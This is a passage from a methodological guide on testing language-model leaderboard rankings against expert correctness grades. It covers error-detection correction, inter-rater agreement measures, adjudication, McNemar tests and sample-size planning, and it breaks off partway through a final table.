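Small tests detect only large differences. With 100 gradings of each version and detection rates of 90% and 60%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 19 to 41 points. With rates of 80% and 70%, it runs from about −2 to 22 and so includes zero. Narrowing that second interval to 5 points on either side of the estimate would take about 570 gradings of each version, or more if a few experts do most of the grading.

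### How missed errors reverse the order

Comparing two styles shows whether style hides errors. To measure how this affects Models A and B, specialists should also plant errors in the two models' own answers. For example, this test might show that the experts miss 10% of A's errors and 40% of B's, and that they never mark a correct answer wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 16% | 22% |
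| Share of errors missed | 10% | 40% |
| Recorded error rate | 14.4% | 13.2% |

Model B now appears more accurate, so the study would wrongly support the raw ranking. If graders miss 10% of A's errors, the 0.73 threshold corresponds to missing about 34.5% of B's.

As with a faulty answer key, equal miss rates would shrink the gap but keep the order. If the experts missed 25% of each model's errors, A would still lead by 4.5 points. Unequal miss rates can nearly erase the gap even when they don't reverse the order. If the experts missed 10% of A's errors and 30% of B's, the recorded error rates would be 14.4% and 15.4%, and a study would need a very large number of prompts to distinguish them.

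### Correcting the recorded rates

If the publisher knows how often experts make each kind of mistake, it can work back to the true rates. Let e be a model's true error rate, d the detection rate and f the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of correct answers that experts fail. The earlier formula for a faulty answer key, rewritten for errors instead of correct answers, gives the recorded rate:

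observed = d·e + f·(1 − e)

Subtracting f from both sides gives observed − f = (d − f)·e, so

true rate = (observed − f) / (d − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade answers, and the same algebra applies to human graders. In the example f is zero, so A's true rate is 0.144/0.90, or 16%, and B's is 0.132/0.60, or 22%.

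Each model needs its own detection rate. Using the average of 75% for both would give 19.2% for A and 17.6% for B, and B would still rank ahead.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The language model Mistral Large graded the same answers, and Fiedler estimated Gemma's lead from its grades in three ways:

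| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Using the same correction for both models made the result worse than no correction. Separate corrections removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. The interval was wide because the formula divides by d − f, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every inaccuracy. A value that low means the judge failed wrong answers hardly more often than correct ones. Experts should do much better than this judge, but if d − f is small for either model, the publisher should improve the grading rather than rely on the formula.

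The detection rate is an estimate. With 100 planted errors and a detection rate of 0.60, its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05. This uncertainty alone means B's corrected error rate could be from about 19% to 26%. A's range is narrower, about 15% to 17%, because experts catch most of A's errors and the estimate of its detection rate is more precise. The limited number of graded prompts widens both ranges.

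False alarms matter most when errors are rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same criticism. It recognized 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. With these rates, the formula barely changes a recorded error rate of 20%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, but it lowers a recorded rate of 5% to about 2%. If the best models on a leaderboard are wrong on only a few percent of prompts, much of the error that experts record could be false alarms. Long answers may also produce more false alarms, because they contain more claims that an expert can wrongly reject, so the publisher should estimate f for each model too.

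### When planted errors mislead

The correction's accuracy depends on how closely planted errors resemble the models' own, and planted errors may be easier to spot. Suppose a specialist changes an answer about cooking in the mountains to claim that water boils at a higher temperature there. If the long version also explains that lower air pressure lowers the boiling point, a careful reader can notice the contradiction without knowing any physics. The short version lacks that explanation, so the test would underestimate how well length hides errors. Whoever plants the mistake must therefore change everything that conflicts with it.

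Planted errors can also be too hard to find. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were harder for people to find than natural bugs that earlier graders had reported. However, the comparison makes natural bugs look easier to find than they are, because it includes only those that somebody had already caught. McAleese and colleagues describe the planted bugs as quite different from the errors language models make.

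Imitated errors can look realistic and still differ from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model wrote faulty programs in the style of beginners, and annotators took 83.7% of them for students' work. But the model mostly made single, tidy logic errors, while the students' errors were more varied and harder to classify. People who plant errors may have a similar problem, because *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) found that models' bugs generally differ from those of human programmers. Models' own errors can also be unusually plausible. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognized fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible.

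Planted errors don't have to match real ones exactly if the publisher cares only about the order of two models. If planted errors are easier to catch than real ones by the same proportion for both models, and false alarms are rare, both corrected error rates will be too low but their order will be right. The order may be wrong if planted errors resemble one model's mistakes more than the other's. Experts may also search harder if they notice that many answers contain planted errors, so only a small share of answers should contain them.

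The best safeguard is to measure detection on real errors as well. The prompts with hidden answer keys provide some of these. For other prompts, a separate team can recheck a random sample of each model's answers, including those that the first experts passed, with as much time as it needs. The publisher can then estimate each model's error rate with a method called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested:

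error rate = rate found by the recheck + λ × (rate recorded for all answers − rate recorded for the rechecked answers)

Here λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose the recheck finds errors in 22% of a sample of B's answers, while the first experts recorded errors in 12% of that sample and 13.2% of all B's answers. With λ at 0.9, B's estimated error rate is 22% + 0.9 × 1.2%, or about 23%. The formula doesn't divide by d − f, so a weak first round of grading harms the estimate less. In Fiedler's biology example, this method put the right model ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

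The recheck must be better than the first round, and having a second person grade the answers may not be enough to make it so. When McAleese and colleagues had contractors regrade answers that another contractor had called flawless, the new rating was much lower in only 6% of cases. When an AI critic had pointed out a possible problem, contractors lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. The comparison is rough because the two groups of answers weren't the same, but it suggests that two people working in the same way can miss the same errors. The team that rechecks the answers therefore needs some advantage besides extra time, such as expertise closer to the subject or a list of suspected errors to investigate.

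## Measuring and settling disagreement among experts

Two careful cardiologists may grade the same answer differently. Rechecking will settle the difference if one of them misread a dose, but not if they favor different treatments for the condition. A publisher has to work out how often its experts disagree, why, and which grade to use.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers to which two experts give the same grade. It is high whenever most answers are correct, because two experts who each pass nearly every answer will agree on most of them. One-sided results similarly inflated the agreement rates in the 2024 Chatbot Arena study.

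*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Suppose two experts each pass 80% of answers and agree on 84%. If they graded at random at those rates, both would pass 64% of the answers and both would fail 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa compares their agreement beyond chance with the most they could have achieved:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

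*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. The statistician Kilem Gwet reasoned that experts guess only on answers they find hard, and that there can't be many of those when nearly all the grades are the same. If π is the average pass rate, his estimate is

chance = 2π(1 − π)

This gives 0.32 in the example, so AC1 is (0.84 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 0.76.

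Now suppose the models improve, so that each expert passes 95% of answers and they agree on 94%.

| | Each expert passes 80% | Each expert passes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 72% | 92% |
| Both fail | 12% | 2% |
| They disagree | 16% | 6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| If one expert fails an answer, chance that the other does too | 60% | 40% |

The experts agree on more answers than before and AC1 has risen, but kappa has fallen. Statisticians call this the *kappa paradox*, and some report AC1 instead. But AC1 can be high even when experts grade badly. If two experts each passed a random 95% of answers without reading them, their AC1 would be about 0.90 and their kappa would be zero.

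Kappa fell because the experts now agree less about which answers are wrong, as the last row of the table shows. A ranking by correctness depends entirely on which answers fail, so a publisher should report the figure in that row for each model, along with the number of answers that both experts passed, that both failed and that they split on. Readers can calculate kappa and AC1 from those counts.

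Kappa and AC2, a version of AC1 for scales, can give very different results for the same ratings. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two experts with PhDs in tax law rated a language model's summaries of 28 issues from Italian court judgments. They gave the form of the summaries the same score out of five 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. AC2 was 0.98, but kappa was −0.11. Piccioli and colleagues conclude that kappa is uninformative when nearly every score is the same.

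The experts' averages imply that one expert gave four summaries a 4, the other gave two summaries a 4, and both gave all the rest a 5. They never gave a 4 to the same summary, so the negative kappa accurately reflects their lack of agreement about which summaries were weaker. This hardly matters for judging the summaries, because there were only six one-point differences. It would matter if the six were failed answers in a comparison of two models.

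Percentage agreement can also mislead when there are three experts. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions about research papers, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows any number of graders, was only 0.34. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds because at least two of three experts always agree on a yes/no question.

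All these measures need enough wrong answers. *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, had all three of its evaluators grade 20 of 101 statements and divided the rest among them. Dividing the work saves money, but if 5% of the statements were wrong, the 20 shared ones would contain about one error. A publisher can add suspected wrong answers to the shared set, but it must then say that the agreement rate doesn't describe ordinary answers.

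### How far specialists agree about AI answers

Nobody seems to have published a large study in which specialists graded whole answers from leading models as simply correct or incorrect. The closest is HealthBench, where physicians marked whether an answer met a rubric item. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians. The marks covered 29,511 pairs of one answer and one rubric item, and nearly every pair had exactly two graders.

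Most other studies measure preferences. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare reports, spreadsheets and other work by AI models and people. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) had five experts, four of them computer scientists, rank long research reports from six AI systems. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) hired specialists in seven fields to choose one answer from each pair of long answers, some by people and some by GPT-3.

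Specialists have also scored particular qualities of an answer. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two clinically trained raters scored 60 AI replies to people in distress on whether each reply soothed the person, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the person's own view of it. In *BenGER* (2026), reviewers graded solutions to German legal problems without knowing who or what had written them.

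| Study | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| HealthBench, in Borgohain and Mariathas | Same mark in 77.5% of cases |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 70.8%, with half credit when only one expert calls a tie |
| Hwang and colleagues | 55.0%, with no credit when only one expert calls a tie |
| Xu and colleagues | Kappa of 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history |
| Chi and colleagues | Kappa of 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing |
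| *BenGER* | Highest and lowest scores for a solution differ by 23.9 points on average |

The HealthBench figure is less impressive once corrected for chance. Physicians marked items as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree in about 65% of cases by chance. A rough calculation gives a kappa of about 0.36 and an AC1 of about 0.65. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote a lower range from HealthBench's creators, 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. That range may be on a different scale from the first figure, because HealthBench also measures agreement with a score that weights the rarer and more common marks equally.

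The way a study treats ties can change its result more than the experts do. Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the AI's work as 1, a preference for the person's as 0 and a tie as 0.5, then calculate

agreement = 1 − |first expert's score − second expert's score|

Two experts choosing at random among the three options would score 56% on this measure, so 70.8% is well short of consensus. Hwang and colleagues report that their figure rises from 55.0% to 82.9% with half credit for ties. That can't be right, since half credit for all of the remaining 45% would add only 22.5 points. The 82.9% would make sense if they gave full credit for ties. Half credit would then produce about 69%, close to the result in *GDPval*.

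Agreement also depends on which models are in the study. Hwang and colleagues found that experts agreed more when the systems differed clearly in quality, and Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models. A high agreement rate from a study of very unequal models is therefore weak evidence of how reliably experts can separate Models A and B.

Several of these estimates rest on little data. Xu and colleagues had 20 questions per field and two or three experts in each field for which they report a kappa. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the interval for endorsing runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The *BenGER* gap depends on how many reviewers read each solution, because the distance between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with each additional reviewer.

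Experts have more room to disagree legitimately about preferences than about correctness. Xu and colleagues argue that their experts differed because they valued completeness, accuracy and clarity differently, not because one of them had judged badly. Hwang and colleagues found that one expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage, while another's gave more weight to citations. *SciArena* (2025), a site where researchers vote on long answers based on scientific literature, also collects preferences. Experts should agree more on correctness than they did in these studies, but the studies don't show how much more.

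### Finding the cause of a disagreement

A publisher can often tell why experts disagree by looking at where the disagreements cluster.

| Cause | How it shows in the grades | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One expert slipped | The expert changes the grade after seeing the other's source | Correct the grade and keep a record of the original |
| The grading rule is vague | Many experts split over the same rule, across different prompts | Rewrite the rule and regrade the answers it affects |
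| The field is divided | Experts keep their grades, and both sides have good sources | Keep both grades |
| The prompt is ambiguous | Experts list different key facts before they see any answer | State which readings count as correct, or drop the prompt for every model |
| The question is outside the expert's specialty | Disagreement falls when closer specialists grade the same answers | Reassign the prompt |

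HealthBench provides the best evidence on ambiguous prompts. A separate group of physicians labeled many of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt was unclear or left out information, 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

This is encouraging because a publisher can fix unclear prompts, but not unsettled medical questions. Physicians may easily agree that a cautious answer is right when the evidence is uncertain, though the study didn't test this explanation. But the labels accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fixing the prompts would leave most of it.

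Harsh or lenient graders explain even less of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in marks to differences between physicians and 15.8% to differences between rubric items. When they removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. A publisher with a similar panel would gain little by trying to identify a single bad grader.

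They overstate disagreement about particular cases by attributing the remaining 81.8% of the variation to it. Their statistical model has no term for the answer being graded, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers that met an item and answers that didn't. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which corresponds to roughly three-fifths of the total variation.

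Some of that may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. HealthBench can't show how much, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. A publisher can measure this inconsistency by having each expert regrade a few answers some weeks later.

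HealthBench provides weaker evidence on whether specialty affects disagreement. Physicians disagreed about as often within their apparent specialty as outside it, but the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, and they acknowledge that this test could easily miss a real effect. The publisher will know its experts' specialties, so it can run a better test by having experts from closely and more distantly related specialties grade the same answers.

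Vague rules are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix before the study starts. Piccioli and colleagues had their two experts discuss ten court judgments together, then mark ten more separately, compare results and rewrite the guidelines. On new judgments, the experts still disagreed about how many legal issues a judgment contained. One found 47 and the other found 37, all of which were also on the first expert's list. They agreed almost perfectly about which legal sources were relevant to a given issue. The same two people can therefore look reliable or unreliable depending on how clearly the task defines what to count.

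### Majority vote and adjudication

With three experts per answer, the publisher can use the grade that two of them share. A majority vote cancels out occasional slips, but it doesn't help with errors that most experts miss and can make the final grade less accurate in those cases.

Suppose each expert, working independently, catches 65% of Model A's errors and 50% of Model B's, and nobody fails a correct answer. A majority of three will catch 72% of A's errors but still only 50% of B's. With A wrong on 16% of prompts and B on 22%, the recorded error rates are:

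| Rule for failing an answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One expert fails it | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| At least two of three experts fail it | 11.5% | 11.0% |
| Any of three experts fails it and an adjudicator agrees | 15.3% | 19.3% |
| True error rate | 16% | 22% |

A single expert would have ranked the models correctly, but the majority vote reverses their order. If experts each catch fewer than half of a model's errors, a majority vote of three catches even fewer.

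Adjudication works better here because one expert who notices the error is enough to trigger it. The last of the three rules assumes that the adjudicator recognizes every real error when someone points it out. A real adjudicator will miss some, and experts who tend to miss the same errors will trigger fewer reviews than these figures imply.

In the study by Chi and colleagues, a majority vote missed some of what specialists saw. About three members of the public rated each reply, and their majority vote found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsing that both clinically trained raters had marked. The clinical raters didn't agree very well with each other about endorsing, so this reference is imperfect, but it includes only the cases on which they did agree.

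The adjudicator should be more specialized in the answer's topic than the first two experts and should not know which model wrote the answer. The form should show the disputed claim and each side's source, but not the experts' names, so that the adjudicator weighs the evidence instead of deferring to a senior colleague. A discussion between the two experts is cheaper and will correct most careless mistakes. However, one expert can give in because the other is more confident or stubborn, so the publisher should keep the grades they gave before talking.

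Adjudication can't help when every expert passes a wrong answer, but the recheck of passed answers described earlier can catch some of these errors. If the adjudicator does the recheck, those answers should be mixed in with the disputed ones so the adjudicator can't assume every answer is doubtful.

### Weighting experts by reliability

A majority vote gives a careless expert as much weight as a careful one. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each grader's reliability from the grades alone. For correct/incorrect grades, it works like this:

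1. Treat the majority grade as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each expert's detection rate and false-alarm rate against that guess.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each answer is wrong.
4. Re-estimate the experts' rates from these probabilities, and repeat until the results stop changing.

Suppose 20% of answers are wrong. Expert 1 detects 90% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, while Experts 2 and 3 each detect 50% and have a false-alarm rate of 10%. If Expert 1 fails an answer and the other two pass it, the odds that it is wrong are

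(0.20 / 0.80) × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.50 / 0.90)² = 1.39

This is a probability of 58%, so the method sides with Expert 1 against the majority.

The method needs at least three experts, unless the publisher has other information. With two experts, there are five unknowns (the error rate, two detection rates and two false-alarm rates) but only three independent numbers from the grades, because the shares for the four possible pairs of grades must add up to 100%. Planted errors and questions with an answer key can provide the missing information.

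A more serious problem is that the method assumes experts make mistakes independently. If Experts 2 and 3 both overlook errors in Model B's polished answers, the method may accept their passing grades as correct, treat Expert 1's valid objections as false alarms, and give Expert 1's grades less weight. The standard version also assigns each expert a single detection rate for all answers, although an expert may catch a smaller share of B's errors than of A's. A publisher should use the method only if each expert has a separate rate for each model and those rates have been checked against known errors.

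### Keeping the spread of grades

When experts in a field are divided over an answer, a single grade hides their disagreement. If three of five specialists pass the answer, the publisher can record 0.6 instead of 1, then add up these fractions for each model as it would ordinary grades. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that keeping all the grades lets readers distinguish an answer that is simply wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians.

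Two experts are too few to measure how much a field disagrees, because they can split one-to-one either when the field is evenly divided or when one of them has made a mistake. The publisher can start with two experts and add three more where adjudication shows a real disagreement. If the split came from a mistake, such as a misread prompt, the publisher should not keep the spread, because recording a fraction of 0.5 would count the mistake as a legitimate opinion.

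The final comparison should be run both with and without the contested answers. If a model leads only when those answers are included, its lead depends on questions the experts haven't settled.

### Experts who agree and are wrong

Graders who share a bias will agree with each other, so they can miss errors even when kappa is perfect. Suppose Model B gives 22 wrong answers in 100, and two experts overlook the same 8 because the answers sound confident. They agree on every answer, so kappa is 1, but they have caught only 64% of the errors.

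Experts who agree about long answers may still all be influenced by length. In HealthBench, physicians were not clearly more likely to disagree about longer answers, but this would be true whether length had no influence on their marks or influenced all of them equally. Telling these cases apart requires an outside reference, such as planted errors.

Agreement between language models and experts can also be falsely reassuring. In the study by Chi and colleagues, two models scored the same replies as the two clinical raters. On endorsing, the models had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the raters' average, while the raters had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other. Chi and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that the models are better judges, because averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual quirks and makes the result easier to match. Averaging would not remove a blind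 spot that both raters share.

### When the model is right and the experts are wrong

Experts can grade only as well as they know the subject. Xu and colleagues required their experts to have at least a bachelor's degree in their field, but one expert preferred an answer about baldness because it gave an environmental cause as well as a hormonal one. The answer claimed that hair survives on the sides and back of the head because they get less sun, which isn't the accepted explanation, so the expert gave it credit for completeness because of a doubtful claim.

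The opposite mistake, failing a correct answer, can do more damage as models improve. Suppose that on 5 of 100 prompts the experts hold an outdated belief. Model A gives the current answer to all five, and Model B repeats the outdated one. The experts will fail A's five answers and pass B's. A's measured accuracy falls from 84% to 79%, and B's rises from 78% to 83%. This reverses their order, and four such prompts would be enough to do so.

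Adding more experts won't correct a wrong grade if they all learned from the same outdated textbook, and their agreement will make the grade look reliable. Requiring experts to give a source helps, because they may discover while looking for one that the guidance has changed. The adjudicator should also see the model's reasons and sources whenever all the experts mark an answer wrong that cites recent evidence.

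Showing experts the case for an answer also risks persuading them of a wrong one. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to reconsider passages where they and a language model had disagreed about relevance, after reading the model's reasons. Experts working near their own field switched to the model's view significantly more often than those judging questions they had written on topics they knew intimately, who tended to call the difference subjective. The study didn't establish who was right, so the switches may have been corrections, but people with shallower knowledge may also have been easier to persuade.

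The adjudicator in these cases should therefore be someone who works on the exact question, and should check the cited evidence directly instead of judging how convincing the argument sounds. Some disputes can be settled without expert opinion, by running the code, repeating the calculation or looking up the current wording of a law. If no available specialist can settle the matter, the right grade is "could not determine", even if every expert on the panel would have failed the answer.

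## Comparing the rankings with the grades

Once every answer has a final grade, the publisher can check which ranking better matches the grades. No published study seems to have tested a style-adjusted ranking against specialists' correctness grades. The closest tests are by Zilinskas and colleagues, who used benchmarks, and Remeli and Hardt, who used answer keys and had language models cast the votes. Researchers in medicine and machine translation have already developed most of the statistical methods the publisher needs.

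### Choosing the model pairs

Grading answers can show which ranking is better only for a *swapped pair*, two models that the raw and adjusted rankings put in opposite orders. If both rankings put Model C above Model D, grading their answers doesn't help a publisher choose between the rankings. Swapped pairs can be rare. In the Compar:IA data, the raw and formatting-adjusted scores implied different winners in 7,273 of 137,113 battles, or 5.3%. A publisher that graded a random sample of all the battles would spend about 95% of its money on comparisons that don't help it choose between the rankings.

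The publisher should choose the pairs before any expert grades an answer. Otherwise it could pick pairs that support the ranking it prefers, perhaps without meaning to. It also has to fix the set of votes, the style features and the exact model versions, because a different month's votes could produce a different list of swapped pairs.

A swapped pair is useful only if each ranking clearly separates the two models. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM in which removing two of 57,477 votes changed the model in first place. When two models are that close, their order is too uncertain to test against the grades. A sensible rule is to keep a pair only if the 95% intervals for one model's raw lead and the other's adjusted lead both exclude zero. For Models A and B, B's raw lead of 35 points and A's adjusted lead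 of 26 would both have to meet this standard. A significant change in one model's score isn't enough, because the score can change without moving the model past another. Zilinskas and colleagues found significant changes for 87 of 116 models after adjusting for formatting, but those changes don't by themselves show that any pair swapped places.

A few models may also account for most of the swapped pairs. Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd to 24th on Compar:IA after the formatting adjustment, so at least 21 models that had ranked below it moved above it. Grading all 21 pairs would mostly test whether Mistral Large 2512 deserved to fall. The publisher can avoid this by using each model in no more than one or two pairs and choosing models from several developers.

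### One expert for both answers

The same expert should grade both models' answers to a prompt. One expert may be so strict that every model's recorded accuracy is 10 points lower than under a more lenient one. If the strict expert grades all of A's answers and the lenient one grades all of B's, A's recorded accuracy falls from 84% to 74%, below B's 78%. If each expert instead grades both models' answers to half of the prompts, both models lose 5 points and A keeps its 6-point lead.

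*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this helps. Professional translators marked errors in translations by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators for each document. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings, and checked how often a repeat of a study confirmed the order of every pair of systems that the first study had found significantly different. In English–German, giving all translations of a document to the same translator roughly doubled that chance compared with having no such rule. Giving each translator the same number of translations from every system, but of different documents, also helped, though generally less.

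These results show that the rankings were more repeatable, but they don't establish that the rankings were right. Pairing cancels an expert's strictness only when that strictness affects both models equally. Pairing doesn't help if an expert fails long answers for trivial slips or overlooks errors in polished ones, so the publisher still needs the rule about material errors and the planted-error test.

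Experts should still grade the two answers one at a time rather than side by side. The computer can choose at random which answer comes first and put answers to other prompts between them, so that the first answer has less effect on the grade for the second.

### The paired test

In the running example, A and B give the following results:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 70% | 14% |
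| A wrong | 8% | 8% |

The models get the same grade on 78% of prompts, which say nothing about which model is more accurate. The other 22% are discordant prompts. If A and B were equally accurate, each would be the only correct one equally often. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain:

χ² = (n_A − n_B)² / (n_A + n_B)

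Here n_A is the number of prompts that only A answered correctly, and n_B is the number that only B did. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In a study of 478 prompts, the expected counts are about 67 and 38, which give (67 − 38)² / (67 + 38), or 8.0. A's lead would then be 6.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 10.2. The publisher should report this interval as well as the test, because readers would interpret a 2-point lead very differently from a 10-point lead.

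Statistical software offers several versions of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the ordinary version above and the mid-p version have similar power, or chance of detecting a real difference, while the exact conditional version and the version with a continuity correction do considerably worse. R's standard function applies the correction by default.

The simple counts can't include weights. If the publisher has graded extra medical prompts and wants to weight the results to match the leaderboard's mix of prompts, it should calculate the weighted gap in accuracy and use a bootstrap for the interval. A *bootstrap* imitates repeating the study by drawing a new sample of the same size from the graded prompts, allowing repeats, and recalculating the gap. The computer does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

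With several swapped pairs, separate tests will sometimes give a significant result by luck. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive even if every pair is equally accurate. The publisher should therefore choose one combined figure in advance:

D = average over the pairs of (accuracy of the model the adjusted ranking puts first − accuracy of the other)

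A positive D supports the adjusted ranking, and a negative D supports the raw one. Bootstrapping over prompts gives a confidence interval for D. The publisher should also report the results for individual pairs, because large gaps in opposite directions can average to near zero.

### How many prompts the test needs

*McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987:

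n = [z_α √p_d + z_β √(p_d − δ²)]² / δ²

Here p_d is the share of discordant prompts and δ is the gap in accuracy. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96, and for 80% power z_β is 0.84. With p_d at 0.22 and δ at 0.06, the formula gives

n = (0.919 + 0.392)² / 0.0036 ≈ 478

So the study needs 478 prompts, or 956 graded answers. *Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test* (Lachin, 1992) compared several such formulas with exact calculations and found Connor's fairly accurate and usually slightly conservative. Even with 478 prompts, the study would have a one-in-five chance of missing A's 6-point lead.

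The number rises steeply as the gap shrinks. These figures keep the share of discordant prompts at 22%:

| Gap in accuracy | Only A correct | Only B correct | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16% | 6% | 171 |
| 8 points | 15% | 7% | 268 |
| 6 points | 14% | 8% | 478 |
| 4 points | 13% | 9% | 1,077 |
| 2 points | 12% | 10% | 4,315 |
| 1 point | 11.5% | 10.5% | 17,266 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts.

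The number of prompts needed also depends on the share that are discordant. If A and B kept the same accuracies but mostly failed on the same prompts, so that only 10% were discordant, 216 prompts would be enough. If their errors were unrelated, about 31% would be discordant and the study would need 673 prompts. A study that gave each model a different set would need about 670 prompts per model, or 1,340 graded answers instead of 956.

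A pilot can estimate the discordant share only roughly. If 11 of 50 pilot prompts are discordant, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 11% to 33%, so the study could need anywhere from 240 to 720 prompts. Earlier results for the same two models, if they exist, are a better guide. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with separate questions for development and final scoring. The rates at which pairs of models agreed on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.99. A small pilot is no use for estimating the gap itself, so the publisher should plan for the smallest gap that would matter to its readers.

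A significant result from a study that is too small can also be misleading. With only 100 prompts, A's measured lead would have to be at least 9.2 points to be significant, which would happen about a quarter of the time. Every such result would overstate A's true lead by half or more. Card and colleagues warn that significant results from underpowered studies can even favor the worse system. They estimated that only 46% of the published improvements they examined came from comparisons with adequate power.

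The study needs even more prompts if experts miss errors. If they miss a quarter of each model's errors, with each miss independent of the others, the recorded gap falls to 4.5 points and the share of discordant prompts falls to 19.5%, which raises the number of prompts needed from 478 to 754.

Riley and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of gradings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. This supports spending money on more prompts before second grades. But they measured only stability, and a second expert may still be worth paying for if the first tends to miss errors in one model's answers.

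### Rank correlation across a leaderboard

A publisher may want to know whether the adjusted ranking is closer to the experts' ranking across the whole leaderboard. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation used in the benchmark comparisons. For N models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [N(N² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. This measure hardly responds to single swaps on a long leaderboard. If the adjusted ranking matched the experts' exactly, and the raw ranking differed only in having two neighbors the wrong way round, the raw correlation would be 0.90 with five models but 0.998 with twenty. Those neighbors might be the models in first and second place.

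To compare the two correlations, the publisher can use a *paired bootstrap*:

1. The computer draws as many models as are on the leaderboard, at random and allowing repeats.
2. It calculates the experts' correlation with the raw ranking and with the adjusted ranking for that draw.
3. It subtracts the raw correlation from the adjusted one.
4. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

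The difference between the two rankings has to be calculated within each draw. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) explains that two measures tested on the same samples share most of their random variation, which is ignored when their separate intervals are compared. The intervals can overlap widely even when one ranking is ahead in nearly every draw.

The meaning of the interval depends on what the computer redraws. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) distinguishes between redrawing the prompts, which shows how much the result might change for the same models on other prompts; redrawing the models, which shows how much it might change for other models on the same prompts; and redrawing both, which allows for both kinds of uncertainty. A publisher that wants to justify style adjustment for next year's models needs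 to redraw both. Strictly, it should also redraw the battles, since the two rankings are estimates from votes.

Ten or twenty models seldom settle the matter. Suppose the experts' correlation is 0.75 with the raw ranking and 0.80 with the adjusted one, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.92 with each other, about the level on Compar:IA after the full adjustment. A standard large-sample approximation gives these intervals for the difference of 0.05:

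| Models | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.11 to +0.21 |
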